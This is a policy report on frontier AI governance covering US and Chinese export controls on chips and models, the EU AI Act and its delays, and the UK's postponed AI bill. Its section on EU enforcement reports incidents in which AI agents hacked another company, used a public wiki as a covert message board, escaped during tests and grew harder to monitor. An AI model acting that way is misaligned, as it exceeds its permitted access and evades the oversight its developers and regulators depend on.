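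Officials who defend these controls mostly worry about what a rival could gain. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, said in the committee's *House Committee Passes Legislation Protecting American Technology* that Congress must ensure that American chips are not "fueling the Chinese Communist Party's military modernization or surveillance state".

A chip export licence depends on who the buyer is and how powerful the chips are, not on whether the buyer tests its models for dangerous abilities. An American laboratory can buy the same chips without promising to test anything. Chip controls might delay Chinese models, but they would delay harmless ones as much as dangerous ones.

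### How the Commerce Department can act alone

The US constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign trade. Congress has delegated much of its control over exports to the executive, as Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, explains. The current delegation is the Export Control Reform Act, which Congress passed in 2018 as part of that year's defence bill. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security applies it in roughly four steps:

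1. The bureau adds an item to its control list, usually by setting technical thresholds.
2. It decides which destinations and buyers require a licence.
3. It chooses how to review applications. Under a "presumption of denial", officials normally refuse. Under "case-by-case review", they weigh each application.
4. It publishes the change as a final rule.

The Act exempts these rules from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and invite comments. The Bureau of Industry and Security relied on that exemption in January 2026 for its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on the day it was published. A president who controls the Commerce Department is therefore the only person whose agreement is needed for most changes to export policy. Congress can take the power back only by passing another law, which the president could veto.

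### Tighter and looser under one law

The American rule on exporting advanced chips to China dates from 7 October 2022, according to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026). It covered chips that combined high processing power with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded by making versions with slower connections. In October 2023, American regulators dropped the connection test and relied on two other measures.

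The rule uses two measures of a chip. Total processing performance is the number of trillions of operations the chip can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 16,000. The other measure, performance density, divides that score by the chip's area, so that a company can't escape the rule by selling several small chips in place of a large one. Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20, to fall below the new thresholds.

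The Biden administration went much further in January 2025, days before it left office. Its AI diffusion rule would have required licences for certain advanced chips worldwide and created the first export controls on model weights, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. The controls on weights applied to some advanced closed models.

Companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule by 15 May. Two days before the deadline, Trump's administration announced that it would rescind the rule and stopped enforcing it. Officials argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with other countries. They promised a formal notice and a replacement but gave no timetable for the replacement, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*.

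The Trump administration also changed its policy on chips for China, announcing a ban on H20 sales in April 2025 and reversing it a few months later. On 8 December, Trump said he would also allow sales of the much more powerful H200 in exchange for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. Critics have questioned whether the fee is legal.

| Date | What the executive did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China | Tighter |
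| October 2023 | Changed the thresholds to catch redesigned chips | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI diffusion rule | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Announced a ban on H20 sales to China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Stopped enforcing the diffusion rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | Allowed H20 sales again | Looser |
| January 2026 | Moved the H200 to case-by-case review | Looser |

Congress voted on none of these changes. The last four came under Trump, so a change of party in the White House can explain the end of the diffusion rule but not the reversal on the H20. Rules were easy to adopt and drop, as in the toy calculation with one veto player.

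The January 2026 rule covers chips that score below 21,000 and have limited memory bandwidth. The exporter must show that sales to China will not delay American orders. The Chinese buyer must screen its customers, including those who use the chips remotely, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment.

The rule also caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at 50% of the number shipped to customers in the United States. Because the limit rises with US shipments, it protects America's relative position but does not fix how much computing power China can buy. Khawam estimates that shipments to China could total nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026.

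The Bureau of Industry and Security called the rule necessary to secure the "national security benefits" of American leadership in AI. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, said controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security). Earlier officials had cited national security to justify keeping such chips out of China. National security is a broad enough concept to support either policy, which leaves much to the president's judgement.

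Export controls can also apply directly to AI models. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used them to make Anthropic withdraw two models. The order worked much like a safety rule, but there was no published standard that other developers could follow to avoid a similar order.

### What the defence bill would change

Congress moved in December 2026 to take back some of the discretion it had delegated. The House's final version of the annual defence bill included three export control bills, and Congress was on track to pass them within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The AI OVERWATCH Act deals with chip sales, and the Match Act with chipmaking equipment, such as machines from the Dutch company ASML. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require chips to have a way of verifying their location.

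Putting the chip provisions in the defence bill makes them harder to veto, because Trump would have to reject the whole bill to stop them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also contains divisions on the State Department, the intelligence agencies, water projects and forests.

The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), introduced in April, would restrict chip exports to China according to a chip's processing score and the date it first went on sale. The Commerce Department could license a data-centre chip that scored 16,000 and went on sale in 2024, but only after giving two congressional committees 30 days' notice, details of the buyer and a certification that the sale would not harm national security. It would have to refuse a licence for an identical chip that first went on sale in June 2026. Any chip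 scoring 21,000 or more would be barred, whatever its age. The stricter rule for newer chips would close the loophole that Nvidia used with the H20, because a company could no longer design a new chip to score just below that limit.

The Senate bill would cancel existing licences and ban new ones until shortly after the administration gave Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. Its thresholds would stay fixed for at least 24 months after that. The Business Times reports that the bill is meant to block the most advanced chips for at least 18 months, so negotiators may have changed the wording since April.

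The duty to notify Congress is much weaker than the ban. Under the ban, a president who wants to sell a chip has to persuade Congress to change the law. If the president only had to notify Congress, Congress would have to pass a joint resolution to block a licence, and the president could veto it. This procedure comes from the law on arms sales. Khawam notes that members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions against arms sales under that law, and that none has blocked a sale.

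Khawam would prefer notification for the most advanced chips too, because a ban could remain in place through inertia after the reasons for it had disappeared. In arms sales, the useful scrutiny mostly happens in private before the formal notice, when a committee leader can place an informal hold on a sale. But that depends on the administration's cooperation, and the Trump administration bypassed such a hold in February 2025, so the sponsors had good reason not to rely on it.

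### A conflict between branches of government

National security concerns helped the chip bill avoid a partisan fight. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version 42 to 2 in January 2026. Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, had introduced it, and most of its cosponsors were Republicans. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the Senate version.

The main opponent was a Republican administration. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, replied "Correct" to a post calling the House bill an assault on presidential authority. A year earlier, the Senate had passed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before those in China. The White House and Nvidia persuaded negotiators to remove it from the 2025 defence bill.

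Companies disagree as well. Chipmakers profit from sales to China, while American AI developers compete with the Chinese firms that would use the chips. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared such exports to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Shortly before the House committee voted, about a dozen conservative influencers posted very similar attacks on the bill, two of which contained the same typo. Nobody has publicly established who, if anyone, paid for the posts, and Nvidia has not confirmed any connection to them.

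A scandal then helped the bill's supporters. On 3 December, senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of chips to China. That day, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His approval allowed them into the defence bill. The scandal probably sped up the measures more than it created support for them, since lawmakers had already moved in July to put all three into the defence bill (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

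National security is only one reason the parties agreed on the chip bills. States do not run export policy, so the bills avoided the dispute over preempting state law that hampered the frontier safety bills. They also rely on an existing agency, and they restrict sales to a foreign rival rather than imposing duties on what American developers do at home, as a safety bill does. A bill that called biological testing a national security measure would still face disputes over state law and over who should do the testing.

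### China's Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The text, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), does two things that are easy to confuse:

| | Registration duty | Draft catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | In force since 16 October 2026 | A proposal; comments closed on 15 November |
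| What it means for exporters | Register the listed technologies before export | 14 technologies banned from export and 26 subject to a licence |
| How long it lasts | Until the revised catalogue takes effect | From the date the final version takes effect |

The catalogue and the registration duty are both based on China's Foreign Trade Law and its regulations on technology trade, so neither needed a vote in the legislature. The ministries asked for comments on the catalogue but applied the registration duty immediately.

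A company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad or licenses it for use there. It must also register if the technology's owner or controller becomes a foreign entity. The commerce ministry has wide discretion to extend the duty to other situations by issuing a notice.

Suppose a company in Hangzhou agrees to license an unpublished model to a firm in Singapore. If the draft list covers the technology, the company must tell the ministry who the parties are, where the technology is going, what it is for and how much the deal is worth. It must also report a deal that began before 16 October if the export is incomplete. The announcement does not require the company to wait for approval, and it sets no penalty, so any punishment would come from the underlying laws.

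China's draft export-control catalogue would be much stricter. It would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

The draft's thresholds for model weights include 10²⁶ FLOP of training computation and 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights. The compute figure matches the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. A model can exceed one of these numbers and fall far below the other, because many large models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter in use and each token, or piece of text. If a model with 2 trillion parameters uses 50 billion of them for each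 token and trains on 20 trillion tokens, its training takes about

6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which is only 6% of the compute threshold. Such a model would be covered only if the parameter count were enough on its own.

The announcement excludes technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers, so DeepSeek's published weights are outside the controls. It is less clear whether the controls cover a first release, because a model is not yet public when its developer decides to publish it. Officials could conceivably treat an open licence as permission for use abroad, though that would be surprising because the government has promised to support open-source AI.

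No final catalogue appears to have followed by early December. If none has, the registration duty still applies but the bans and licences do not. The wait could be long, since the ministries published an earlier draft revision in late 2022 and the final text only on 21 December 2023, according to *因时而变* (段, 鲁 and colleagues, 2024), by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun. The lawyers found that the final version dropped some items and narrowed some of the new entries on frontier technology, partly in response to industry comments. AI companies might win similar concessions this time.

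China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) describes the aims of the announcement as safeguarding national security and protecting core technologies. These aims have little to do with unsafe AI, and 12 of the 40 technologies are for making solar panels. The commerce ministry calls the revision routine and says it targets no particular country, according to Yicai Global. The same ministry has accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" when the US restricts exports to Chinese companies (MOFCOM).

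### Catching violations

Under the US Export Control Reform Act, a wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. The government can also seek a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction, so an illegal shipment worth $100 million could cost the exporter $200 million.

A large penalty deters violations only if the government is reasonably likely to find them. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the January rule to add only about 100 licence applications a year, but checking how chips are used after approval is harder than reviewing applications. A US laboratory can confirm a chip's speed before export, but it can't tell who will use the chip a year later. For that, the bureau relies on the exporter's certifications and on the Chinese buyer's screening of its own customers.

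Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, found "significant verification challenges" in these conditions, Khawam reports. Once the chips are in China, the buyer can move them, and the most likely buyers have documented links to the Chinese military. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that no policy can allow sales to China, be enforceable and protect national security all at once. He would ban all AI chip exports to China.

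A complete ban would simplify one part of enforcement, because any recently exported AI chip found in China would be evidence of a violation. When some sales are legal, investigators must also work out whether a chip came through a licensed deal. But a ban would let smugglers charge more, and inspectors would still have to find the chips.

The best-known smuggling case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia products. A federal indictment alleges that it helped divert sensitive AI technology to China, which Megaspeed denies. According to PBS News, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang told senators that he now believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled. He also said Nvidia had complied with export controls, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company, according to Newsweek. The case suggests that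 investigators can trace a large operation through a third country, but it doesn't show how many others they miss. If the Chip Security Act's location checks work, officials could notice that a chip was in the wrong country without waiting for an informant.

China's commerce ministry can probably catch many unregistered sales of companies or patents, because those deals leave records. Model weights are harder to track, since an employee could copy the files to a foreign server without signing a contract. Registration at least lets the ministry see which technologies companies are exporting before it decides what to ban. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) learned about algorithms in much the same way, by making companies register them.

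### Do controls speed up a rival's self-reliance?

The main criticism of American chip controls is that they give China a stronger reason to build its own chips. Sacks argued that strict controls had helped Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei and Cambricon gain market share while costing American companies revenue. If Chinese AI ran on American chips, the United States would keep some leverage.

A toy calculation shows the assumptions this argument requires. Suppose Chinese factories make the equivalent of 450,000 H200s in 2026, about half the number Khawam estimates the January rule would let China import. Suppose also that domestic output grows by 50% a year if China imports 900,000 H200s a year, but doubles every year if it imports none, because Chinese companies have nowhere else to buy.

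| Year | Chips China gets with imports | Chips China gets without imports |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1,350,000 | 450,000 |
| 2027 | 1,575,000 | 900,000 |
| 2028 | 1,913,000 | 1,800,000 |
| 2029 | 2,419,000 | 3,600,000 |
| 2030 | 3,178,000 | 7,200,000 |

The growth rates are invented and favor the critics' argument. Even so, China gets fewer chips each year with the controls than without them until 2029, and its total since 2026 does not catch up until 2030. Someone who accepts the critics' whole argument could still support the controls if they expect the next three years to decide the AI race, but might reasonably oppose them if they expect a long competition. If the controls barely affected Chinese investment, they would keep China behind for much longer.

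Some evidence suggests that China would pursue self-reliance even when it can buy American chips. After Washington allowed H20 sales again, Beijing told companies not to buy the chips. It later told technology companies to pause their H200 orders, and it reportedly made some approvals conditional on also buying domestic chips. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, said in January 2026 that China was importing chips "to catch up better". Sacks himself said that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). His policy can't make China dependent on American chips if China limits how many it buys.

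Beijing's reluctance may partly have been a bargaining tactic, as McGuire believes. Chinese developers are short of computing power. Alibaba's top AI scientist said there was at most a 20% chance that a Chinese company would lead the world in AI within five years, mainly because of the lack of computing power. This suggests the controls were holding back Chinese developers, even if they helped Chinese chipmakers.

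China's export controls could eventually hurt China in a similar way, because foreign customers who cannot license a Chinese model have more reason to use an American one or build their own. Exempting open-source technology greatly reduces this risk, because foreigners will keep access to the Chinese models they can already download.

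## The European Union's AI Act

Export controls on chips and models came from ministries that could act almost alone. The European Union (EU) chose a much slower route, a new statute that needed the agreement of both the European Parliament and the Council, where the 27 national governments vote. The AI Act became law in 2024 and covers everything from software that screens job applicants to frontier models. Under the Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine developers or order them to withdraw a model from the European market.

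The EU's view of the risk changed while legislators were still writing the law. According to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, the Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems into unacceptable, high and limited risk, and Parliament and the Council later added a chapter on general-purpose models. In September 2023, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen quoted to Parliament a warning by AI scientists and executives that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Legislators then had to address that concern in a product safety law they had already partly written.

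### How three institutions agreed

Only the Commission can formally propose an EU law of this kind, and Parliament and the Council must then adopt the same text. In the Council, a law normally needs the support of 15 governments that represent 65% of the EU's population.

Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, which included duties for developers of "foundation models". That November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for such models. They argued that the Act should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, and they proposed codes of conduct with no penalties at first. France and Germany also had companies to protect. Mistral, in Paris, had a former French digital minister as an adviser, and Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, had backing from large German companies.

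The three governments came close to having a veto. They represent about 47% of the EU's population, well above the 35% needed to block a law, but a blocking minority must also include at least four governments. Almost any fourth country would have been enough. Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after roughly 36 hours of talks over three days. France kept looking for allies until early February 2024, when the ambassadors of all 27 governments endorsed the text. Parliament approved it in March by 523 votes to 46.

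The deal made the duties binding but applied the strict ones only to the largest models. It also left most of the detail to a code of practice that developers would help to write. The three governments therefore had to accept binding duties but got much of what they wanted on how those duties would work. The drafters trimmed the law to win over everyone with a veto, and they also postponed the hard decisions. For example, the Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity without defining it. Vague wording made agreement easier in 2023 but left more work for whoever had to apply the law.

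### Duties for the largest models

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. On the earlier assumptions, that much training would cost about $14 million. The Act has no revenue threshold, so it also covers a laboratory that has spent heavily on training but has no revenue.

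A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and can argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk. It might need that power for models that use only some of their parameters at a time. The two-trillion-parameter model in the earlier Chinese example took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, only 60% of the European threshold.

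Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to:

1. evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
2. assess and reduce the systemic risks;
3. report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay";
4. protect the model and the infrastructure it runs on.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists risks including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. No developer needs the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

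The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. California's SB 53 imposes similar duties with much smaller fines.

### A voluntary code behind a binding duty

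Thirteen independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice after hearing from about 1,000 companies, academics, civil society groups and others, according to PYMNTS's *EU Publishes Final AI Code of Practice to Guide Compliance*. The Act had set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code, but the Commission published it on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties it explains took effect.

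The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and it makes the vague parts of Article 55 more precise. For instance, the article requires serious incidents to be reported "without undue delay", and the chapter sets a deadline of two days for an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

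Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Article 55 binds every provider of a model with systemic risk, including Meta, which refused to sign the code. The code affects only how a company shows that it complies. Google can show that it followed the steps in the code, while Meta must persuade the Commission that it has found another adequate way to meet the same duty, which probably means more legal work and more questions. If Google signed the code and then ignored it, it would lose its easiest defence but would not automatically have broken the Act. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the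 code into account when it sets a fine.

Following the code protects a company less than following a technical standard would. If a company follows an official European ("harmonised") standard, the law presumes that it complies with the duties the standard covers. The European Parliament briefing points out that the code carries no such presumption, so the Commission could find that a company that followed the code had still broken the Act. The code also lets each developer propose its own criteria for how much risk is acceptable. Like California's law, this tempts companies to be vague, although the Commission can tell a company that its risk measures are inadequate and order it to do more.

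### Missing standards and missing authorities

The code covers only general-purpose models. For high-risk systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, the Act relied on harmonised standards. In May 2023, a year before the Act became law, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. The bodies missed the first deadline of April 2025 and an extended one that August. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still working on the rest. The Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models by then.

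National governments were late too. The Act relies on them to appoint the authorities that supervise most high-risk systems, and each had to name a single point of contact by 2 August 2025. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had reported theirs to the Commission, according to a parliamentary briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Some of the other 19 may have chosen an authority without reporting it, but companies there could hardly have been confident about whom to ask.

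The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models itself, so it doesn't have to wait for national governments. A Commission official told Soares in July 2026 that the office had 145 staff, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. It can also call on a Scientific Panel of 60 outside experts. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page lists the members, who include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and several specialists in testing models for dangerous abilities. Most of them have other jobs, but the panel gives the office access to people it probably couldn't hire.

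The panel started slowly as well. Developers' duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. In *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts in the meantime. After that year, the Commission wrote that the panel had "recently held its first meeting", so it can't have filled much of the enforcement gap.

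### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amending the Act on 19 November 2025. Parliament adopted the final text on 16 June 2026, and the European Parliament and Council signed it on 8 July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied.

| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
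|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's powers to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and lending | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
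| New bans on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The Commission had wanted the high-risk rules to start sooner if the standards were ready, and by the new dates at the latest. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, which companies can plan around.

The Omnibus also centralised some enforcement. The AI Office now supervises AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and those built into the largest online platforms. So it would supervise ChatGPT, which runs on OpenAI's own models, while a national authority would normally supervise a bank's chatbot built on the same models. This makes the EU less dependent on slow national governments but gives more work to a small office.

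The EU took more than three years to pass the Act but less than eight months to delay a large part of it, even though, in theory, having many veto players makes a law hard to undo. The Act's deadline helps explain the speed, because blocking the Omnibus would not have kept things as they were. Companies would have faced the high-risk rules on 2 August without the standards that explained how to comply, so even a supporter of those rules could prefer a delay. The content of the changes fits the theory better, since the institutions agreed to postpone the high-risk duties but kept most of them.

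### The case for delay

The competitiveness argument is that Europe has few leading AI companies and shouldn't burden them with rules that companies elsewhere don't face. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, made a version of this argument in a 2024 report on the European economy. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause, but four months later the Commission proposed one for the high-risk rules.

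The companies argued, with good reason, that manufacturers who redesigned products before the standards existed might have to redesign them again afterwards. Small companies would have found this hardest because they have fewer engineers and lawyers. The risk of redesigning twice is a stronger argument for delay than the general one about competitiveness, which would count against almost any rule at any time.

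The US government also objected to European regulation. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance warned a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google in 2026 under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said the EU would pay "a very big price", Soares reports.

The Omnibus is poor evidence that American pressure worked. The duties for the largest general-purpose models fall mainly on American companies, and the EU did not change the content or dates of those duties. It delayed rules that apply to thousands of European manufacturers, banks and employers. Complaints from European industry better explain this choice. American pressure might instead affect how readily the Commission imposes fines, but the Commission had not yet had to decide whether to fine anyone.

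Supporters of the original timetable replied that a delay puts companies that prepared on time at a disadvantage to those that waited. It also leaves job applicants unfairly rejected by software in early 2027 without the protection that legislators had promised. And if the EU moves one deadline, governments and standards bodies have less reason to take the next one seriously.

Some critics thought the Omnibus did too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the changes were "more cosmetic than real" and only delayed the problem. The criticism is largely fair, because a company that could not afford to comply in 2026 is unlikely to find it much cheaper in December 2027, unless the new standards make compliance simpler.

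### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after news broke that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post, according to 高. The Commission can now respond to such an incident in increasingly forceful ways, which Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out:

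1. **Ask questions.** The Commission can demand documents and information, and can fine a company for a false or misleading answer.
2. **Test the model.** It can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do it, and the provider must give them access.
3. **Order changes.** It can require a provider to reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Usually the two sides talk first, and the Commission can make any promises the provider offers legally binding.
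4. **Fine the provider.**

So far the Commission has mainly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with copyright rules. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to describe how they stopped people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored use after release (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

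These requests exposed poor compliance during the year without enforcement. Developers had been required to publish a summary of their training data since August 2025, but Euractiv found that many had published only a sketchy one or none. The duty was binding and carried a large fine, but it achieved little while nobody could impose the fine.

In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about another case, in which its agents used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the case for weeks before confirming it publicly. The Commission would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the Act's requirement to report without undue delay. They also can't tell whether the incident was serious enough for the requirement to apply.

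By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Act's new powers may have encouraged this but were not essential, because Anthropic had offered the agency access to an earlier Mythos model before August (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

The Commission then turned to the companies' escaped agents. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily provided documents about them, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised by Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In November it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk (2026), in *The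 EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In early December the Commission was assessing the replies, and Bloomberg reported that it could open formal investigations that month (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had not announced a fine or ordered a company to withdraw a model.

An investigation would have to settle whether the Act covers the incidents. The agents escaped during tests, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin think this exemption covers the tests. It does not extend to "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, a definition that does not fit well with an agent accidentally breaking into another company.

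The Commission has a better argument if any of the models was already on sale in Europe, because its provider would then have had to protect the model and to assess and reduce its risks. It could also argue that a company whose agents keep escaping has not properly assessed the risks of the closely related models it sells. But if the lawyers are right, the EU's most detailed rules on loss of control would not apply in the place where control has failed. To fix this, legislators would have to amend the Act with the agreement of the same institutions that struggled over it in 2023.

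### Did the law create the capacity it needed?

Some of the EU's capacity exists only because of the Act. The Commission created the AI Office in 2024 to apply the law, and the Act also established the Scientific Panel and the legal power to demand access to a model. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts, which would increase the office's staff by about a quarter if the 2027 budget includes them. Hiring dozens of AI safety specialists would have been much harder to justify while the law might still have failed to pass.

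The new enforcement capacity is still small. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that helped organise a public call for firm enforcement, told Soares that only about 35 people worked on it and that they should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. Three other organisations warned in an open letter, which Uuk summarises, that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They asked the EU to develop ways to check claims about training computation and test results. Without these, a developer could report that a model had used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold, and the AI Office would struggle to prove otherwise.

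The EU retreated on high-risk systems, with the Commission proposing to delay the rules for them. Lack of capacity can be only part of the explanation. Dozens of national authorities have to supervise thousands of companies under these rules, while the AI Office deals with a few dozen model providers. But general-purpose models also lacked harmonised standards, and the Commission arranged a code of practice to fill the gap. The Act also lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself when the standards bodies are late. It could have tried this for the high-risk rules, though the work would have been considerable. It chose instead to propose a delay when European companies were asking for one.

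The new dates will test whether the delay was mainly about preparation. The high-risk rules are due to start in December 2027, and 14 months before then CEN and CENELEC had published only one standard. If the others are late again, companies will have the same good argument for another postponement, and the EU institutions have already shown that they can agree on one quickly.

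## The United Kingdom's AI testing institute and its postponed AI bill

The European Union had to win over 27 governments before it could regulate frontier models, and it hired most of its enforcement staff afterwards. Britain started from an easier position. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, is among the strongest public testers of frontier models in the world, and the Labour Party has held a large majority in the House of Commons since July 2024. Yet Parliament had passed no law on frontier AI by the beginning of December 2026, which suggests that expertise and concentrated power are not enough to produce a binding rule.

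Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in 2024, so more than 80 of its own MPs would have had to vote with the opposition to defeat a government bill. The House of Lords, the unelected second chamber, can delay most bills by about a year but can't block them. By convention, it doesn't reject a bill that the governing party promised in its manifesto, and Labour had promised the AI bill.

### A promise from 2024

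Britain's official view of the danger dates from the first AI Safety Summit, which the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The governments there, including those of the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which placed no duty on any company. They agreed that powerful AI had the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", as Ilott and Leung recall in *Our First Year*. Ilott directed the testing institute that Sunak set up that month, and Leung was its chief technology officer.

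Labour's 2024 manifesto went further, promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), reports that the new government repeated the commitment that July in the King's Speech, which sets out the laws a government plans to pass. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said Labour would make the companies' voluntary commitments mandatory. The government also promised to turn AISI into a statutory body, according to ControlAI, a group that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI.

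Officials began to draft a bill which, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, aimed to address the public-safety risks of frontier AI while supporting the government's plans for growth. Ministers then postponed it twice. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that they had delayed it to align with the new Trump administration. In June it reported that they wanted a broader bill, which would also cover copyright and take at least another year.

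Parliament did give ministers one related power. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets them make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content. Rough reports that they had not used the power by October 2026.

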